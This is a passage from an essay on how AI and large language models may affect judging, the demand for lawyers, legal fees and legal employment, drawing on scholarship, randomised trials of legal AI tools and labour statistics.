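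Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, grants for the sake of argument that perfect prediction will arrive but still objects to it. Predictable law helps people plan, and a machine that answers every legal question would help them do this very well. But predictability also protects people from arbitrary power, and for that they need to be able to understand and contest the rules, so an answer from an inscrutable system would not be enough. Weber also fears that software which treats each person as a unique collection of data would erode the idea that the same law applies to everyone.

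Pasquale objects that automation only moves responsibility from judges and lawyers to programmers. He argues that legal reasons must come in ordinary language from a person who can answer for them. He accepts automation for simple matters, such as getting a fishing licence from a chatbot. In 2019 he wrote that even the keenest supporters of automation did not want robot judges handing down prison sentences, but researchers are now comparing the sentences LLMs give with those judges give.

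LLMs weaken one part of Pasquale's case because they give reasons in ordinary language. Posner replies that those reasons may not be what produced the decision, but he says much the same about human judges, whose published opinions give an "official story" that can differ from their motives. The stronger objection is that nobody can hold the model to account. Markou adds that using it would move discretion to the people who choose the training data, set the thresholds and handle exceptions, rather than remove it. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, similarly reject the idea that consulting LLMs about the meaning of legal text makes judging more objective.

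Posner expects judges to keep their jobs and rely on AI, sometimes without saying so. One federal appellate judge disclosed asking a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not decide the case. For close calls, Posner wants a human "to flip the coin so we can argue about it". But the parties cannot argue with advice they never see, so this would preserve accountability only if judges disclosed what the model told them.

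## Lawyers' jobs and the price of legal work

Talley's doubt that analytics will substantially displace lawyers is partly a prediction about demand. Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Software that takes over one legal task substitutes for the people who did it, but it can complement the rest of the profession, because a cheaper service attracts more clients, who also need the remaining tasks done. Lawyers lose work overall only if this extra demand is too small to make up for the work software takes over.

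Talley made a similar case to Bryla, in an interview that his chronology places between about 2018 and 2023. When he started law school in 1991, he had to fetch books to find cases. Within a year or two he could search the databases Westlaw and Lexis from a computer, and lawyers who didn't learn to do so "got left in the dust quickly". He expects most AI tools to complement lawyers in the same way. His suggestion that labelling data could put lawyers "in extreme demand" now looks wrong, since GPT-4 could read charters without labelled examples. His broader argument doesn't depend on labelling, but it holds only if some part of legal work stays scarce while the rest gets cheap.

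### When cheaper work means more work

Take an invented example. A legal matter takes 100 hours at $500 an hour, and 40 of those hours go on document review. Software cuts the review to 4 hours, so the matter takes 64 hours and costs $32,000 instead of $50,000. For a firm that handles 100 such matters a year, the totals are:

| | Before | After, same number of matters | After, 56% more matters |
|---|---|---|---|
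| Matters | 100 | 100 | 156 |
| Review hours | 4,000 | 400 | 624 |
| Other hours | 6,000 | 6,000 | 9,360 |
| Total hours | 10,000 | 6,400 | 9,984 |

The firm needs about 56 percent more matters to keep its lawyers' total hours the same. With that increase, the people who did the review still work 84 percent fewer hours, while their colleagues work 56 percent more. Most document reviewers could therefore be displaced even if the profession as a whole is not.

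Clients in the last column spend about $5 million, the same as before. At a constant hourly rate, lawyers' total hours stay level only if clients' total spending does, so a 36 percent price cut has to bring in 56 percent more business. That seems unlikely for mergers, because few companies will buy a competitor just to save $18,000 on lawyers. It is more plausible where people now go without a lawyer. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), about three quarters of the 15 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve someone who cannot afford one. In debt collection cases in Los Angeles, only 6 percent of defendants respond. But a person sued over a credit card bill would need a price far below $32,000.

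The price may not fall, either. A firm that bills by the hour loses $18,000 per matter when it adopts the software, so it has a reason to adopt it slowly or to raise its rate. At $781 an hour, the client would again pay $50,000. A firm that charges a fixed fee keeps the saving until a competitor undercuts it. If the price stays at $50,000, clients have no reason to bring more matters, and lawyers' hours fall by 36 percent. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) told lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for the time they work, including time spent instructing an AI tool and reviewing its output. That rules out charging for the 36 saved hours, but not raising the hourly rate.

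Professional rules also limit who can compete on price. *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession* (Simon, Lindsay and colleagues, 2018) describes state laws that bar non-lawyers from practising law and an ABA rule that bars them from owning any part of a law firm. Arizona dropped its ownership ban in 2021. Such rules protect lawyers' jobs directly, but they also hold back price cuts that could create more work.

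The case in the title suggests that the lawyers' monopoly may shrink as machines improve. David Lola worked for the law firm Skadden, earning $25 an hour to review documents, most of which software had already marked. He sued for overtime pay, which US law denies to people practising law. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the claim go ahead, reasoning that someone who "undertakes tasks that could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" is not practising law. The ruling was about overtime, so it doesn't allow software companies to sell legal advice. But if other courts adopted the same test, every task a machine could do alone would fall outside the monopoly.

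Demand for lawyers also depends on how much law there is. Pasquale and Cashwell (2015), in *Four Futures of Legal Automation*, argue that regulation matters as much as technology. In their scenarios, heavy automation combined with deregulation leaves little of the profession, while new legal rights and duties bring lawyers more work and probably higher pay.

### Two early forecasts

Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, estimated how many hours software would save large firms. They used invoices to corporate clients from 2012 to early 2015, on which lawyers had recorded the task they did in each block of time. Remus and Levy then sorted the tasks by how much of each they thought software could take over.

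| Expected effect | Examples | Share of hours | Assumed saving | Effect on total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Document review | 4.1% | 85% | −3.5% |
| Moderate | Due diligence, drafting, legal analysis and strategy | 39.0% | 19% | −7.4% |
| Light | Legal writing, fact investigation, negotiation, court appearances | 56.0% | 5% | −2.8% |

The total is a little under 14 percent, which Remus and Levy give as 13 percent. They expected firms to take about five years to adopt the technology, so they put the loss at 2.5 percent a year if the amount of legal work stayed the same. Even associates in their first two years spent only 8.5 percent of their hours on document review, a much smaller share than in the invented example. Firms had already handed much of that work to contract lawyers like Lola.

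The law professors John McGinnis and Russell Pearce expected a bigger upheaval. In a 2014 article that Remus and Levy quote, they predicted that machine intelligence would "trigger the end of lawyers' monopoly". McGinnis also expected it to reduce many lawyers' incomes, according to Pasquale and Cashwell.

Remus and Levy had better data, but their low estimate of the total time saved depends on software being poor at writing and other loosely structured work, which was true in 2017 but no longer is. If software cut the time lawyers spend on tasks in the "light" group by 19 percent, the same as in the "moderate" group, the total reduction would be about 21.5 percent, and legal work would have to grow by 27 percent to make up for it. A 19 percent saving is probably too high for court appearances and too low for legal writing.

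### What the trials measured

Randomised trials now give direct estimates for some of these tasks. Because researchers decide by chance who gets the AI, they can attribute differences in the results to it. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two tools from 2024: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, reports that 127 law students each completed six tasks, two without AI and two with each tool.

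Productivity rose by 50 to 130 percent in five of the six tasks. A 50 percent gain, if it were all time saved, would cut a three-hour task to two hours. The students' work was also considerably better in four of the tasks, but not in contract drafting. These results were clearly better than GPT-4's in the first such trial. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made law students consistently faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts the average time saving in that trial at 22 percent.

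The most instructive experiment on the question of demand involves work done by court staff. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each requirement and cites the passages it relied on. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 25.9 percent faster and 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement.

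The Los Angeles court needs the help, because its attorneys have only about four minutes per case. In an audit of 188 of the court's default judgments, 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment. The research assistants doing the audit took 14.1 minutes per case. If the assistant saved a quarter of that time, a careful review would still take over ten minutes, more than twice the time the court's attorneys have now. The two timings are not strictly comparable, because the auditors were building a dataset. Still, they show how a tool that saves time on each case could leave staff with just as much work, if the court used the saved time to check properly. Some of its judges are already considering a stricter reading of the evidence rules, even though this would require more review.

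All of these trials used law students and fairly short tasks. Experienced lawyers might save less time because they already work faster, or more time because they can spot bad answers sooner.

### The cost of checking

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. By late 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions dealing with material invented by AI, many of them involving people who represented themselves. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate because it leaves out sound filings and false citations that nobody noticed.

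The ABA's 2024 opinion makes lawyers responsible for checking what AI tools produce, with the amount of checking depending on the tool and the task. If checking added 6 hours to the hypothetical matter, it would take 70 hours instead of 64, and the firm would need 43 percent more matters rather than 56 percent to keep its lawyers busy. The duty to supervise therefore preserves some legal work, as Talley expected, but the client pays for that work.

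Better tools can reduce the work of checking AI output. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, students using Vincent AI introduced about as many invented facts and citations as students without AI, while those using o1-preview introduced more. Design also affects how quickly people can work with the output. *Building a Better Lawyer*, by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, reports an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of the important passages in legal complaints cut the time for a task by 30 percent. Worledge and colleagues note that AI summaries of the same complaints saved no time on their own. Highlighting keeps readers in the original text, where they can confirm a point immediately. Lawyers seem to want this kind of help. In a survey covered by LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025), 35 percent named easier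 verification as the change most likely to increase their use of AI, compared with 21 percent who named greater accuracy.

### What has happened to jobs

Lawyers have adopted AI quickly, if weekly use counts as adoption. Law360, a legal news service, surveyed 395 law-firm lawyers and 111 in-house lawyers between November 2025 and January 2026 for *What Attorneys Really Think About AI*. Penton (2026) reports that 70 percent of the law-firm lawyers used AI at least once a week, up sharply from the year before. A third of the law-firm lawyers had received no AI training. The weekly-use figure includes lawyers who only ask a chatbot to tidy one email a week, so it is weak evidence of how many hours of work AI has replaced.

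Employment in US legal services has kept growing. The sector had 1,251,200 jobs in October 2026, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That was 1.9 percent more than a year earlier, while total nonfarm employment grew by about 0.6 percent. This is good evidence against large-scale displacement so far, but the legal services total includes paralegals and secretaries and leaves out self-employed lawyers and those employed by other kinds of company. Mehta points out in *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone* that the total doesn't separate lawyers from support staff or junior jobs from senior ones, so gains in one group could hide losses in another.

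There is a hint of such a difference in pay. The median lawyer earned $159,670 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 5.6 percent more than the Bureau had reported for the previous May. The median paralegal earned $62,890, 3.1 percent more than the $61,010 reported a year earlier. The Bureau also expects the number of lawyers to grow by 4 percent from 2024 to 2034 and the number of paralegals to barely change. Its projections from a year earlier, given in *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), were for growth of 5.2 percent for lawyers and 1.2 percent for paralegals from 2023 to 2033. This pattern is consistent with AI complementing lawyers and replacing some of their assistants' work, but one year's pay figures could reflect many other things.

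New graduates may be especially exposed to AI because they do much of the work that it does well. Gray and Taylor (2026) report in *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025* that graduates of US law schools found 7.7 percent fewer jobs than the class before. The class was 7.0 percent smaller, so its employment rate of 92.8 percent was still the second highest on record. Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 7.5 percent fewer graduates, their first cut since the class of 2014.

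Gray asks whether generative AI is part of the reason. It probably had little to do with the overall fall, which has better explanations, including a federal hiring freeze that helped cut graduates' federal jobs by 37 percent. The timing also suggests that AI wasn't the main cause at the large firms. They usually pick these recruits about two years before graduation, which for this class was in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Their expectations of AI could still have influenced them. The next few classes will be a better test, and Gray and Taylor already expect a further drop at large firms for the class of 2026, because summer programmes for students have shrunk.

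Firms are also hiring many experienced lawyers. Mehta cites a survey of 141 US and Canadian firms that hired 3,296 lawyers from other employers and 3,039 new associates in 2025. One would expect this if AI made junior work cheap and judgment more valuable, but firms also hire this way when they are busy and can't wait for beginners to learn.

Hiring fewer beginners could eventually make experienced lawyers scarce. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Axios in *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) that junior work has always trained lawyers as well as earned fees, and that automating it leaves them nothing to learn on. A trial with about 100 law students, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, is somewhat reassuring. Students who had used AI to summarise the law on a topic were then better than the others at applying that law without AI.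 When everyone later used AI to revise their work, weak memos often improved but some strong ones got worse. One of the researchers, Daniel Schwarcz, advises in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that lawyers use AI only where they can assess its reasoning. A short trial cannot show whether people can acquire that ability without years of routine work.
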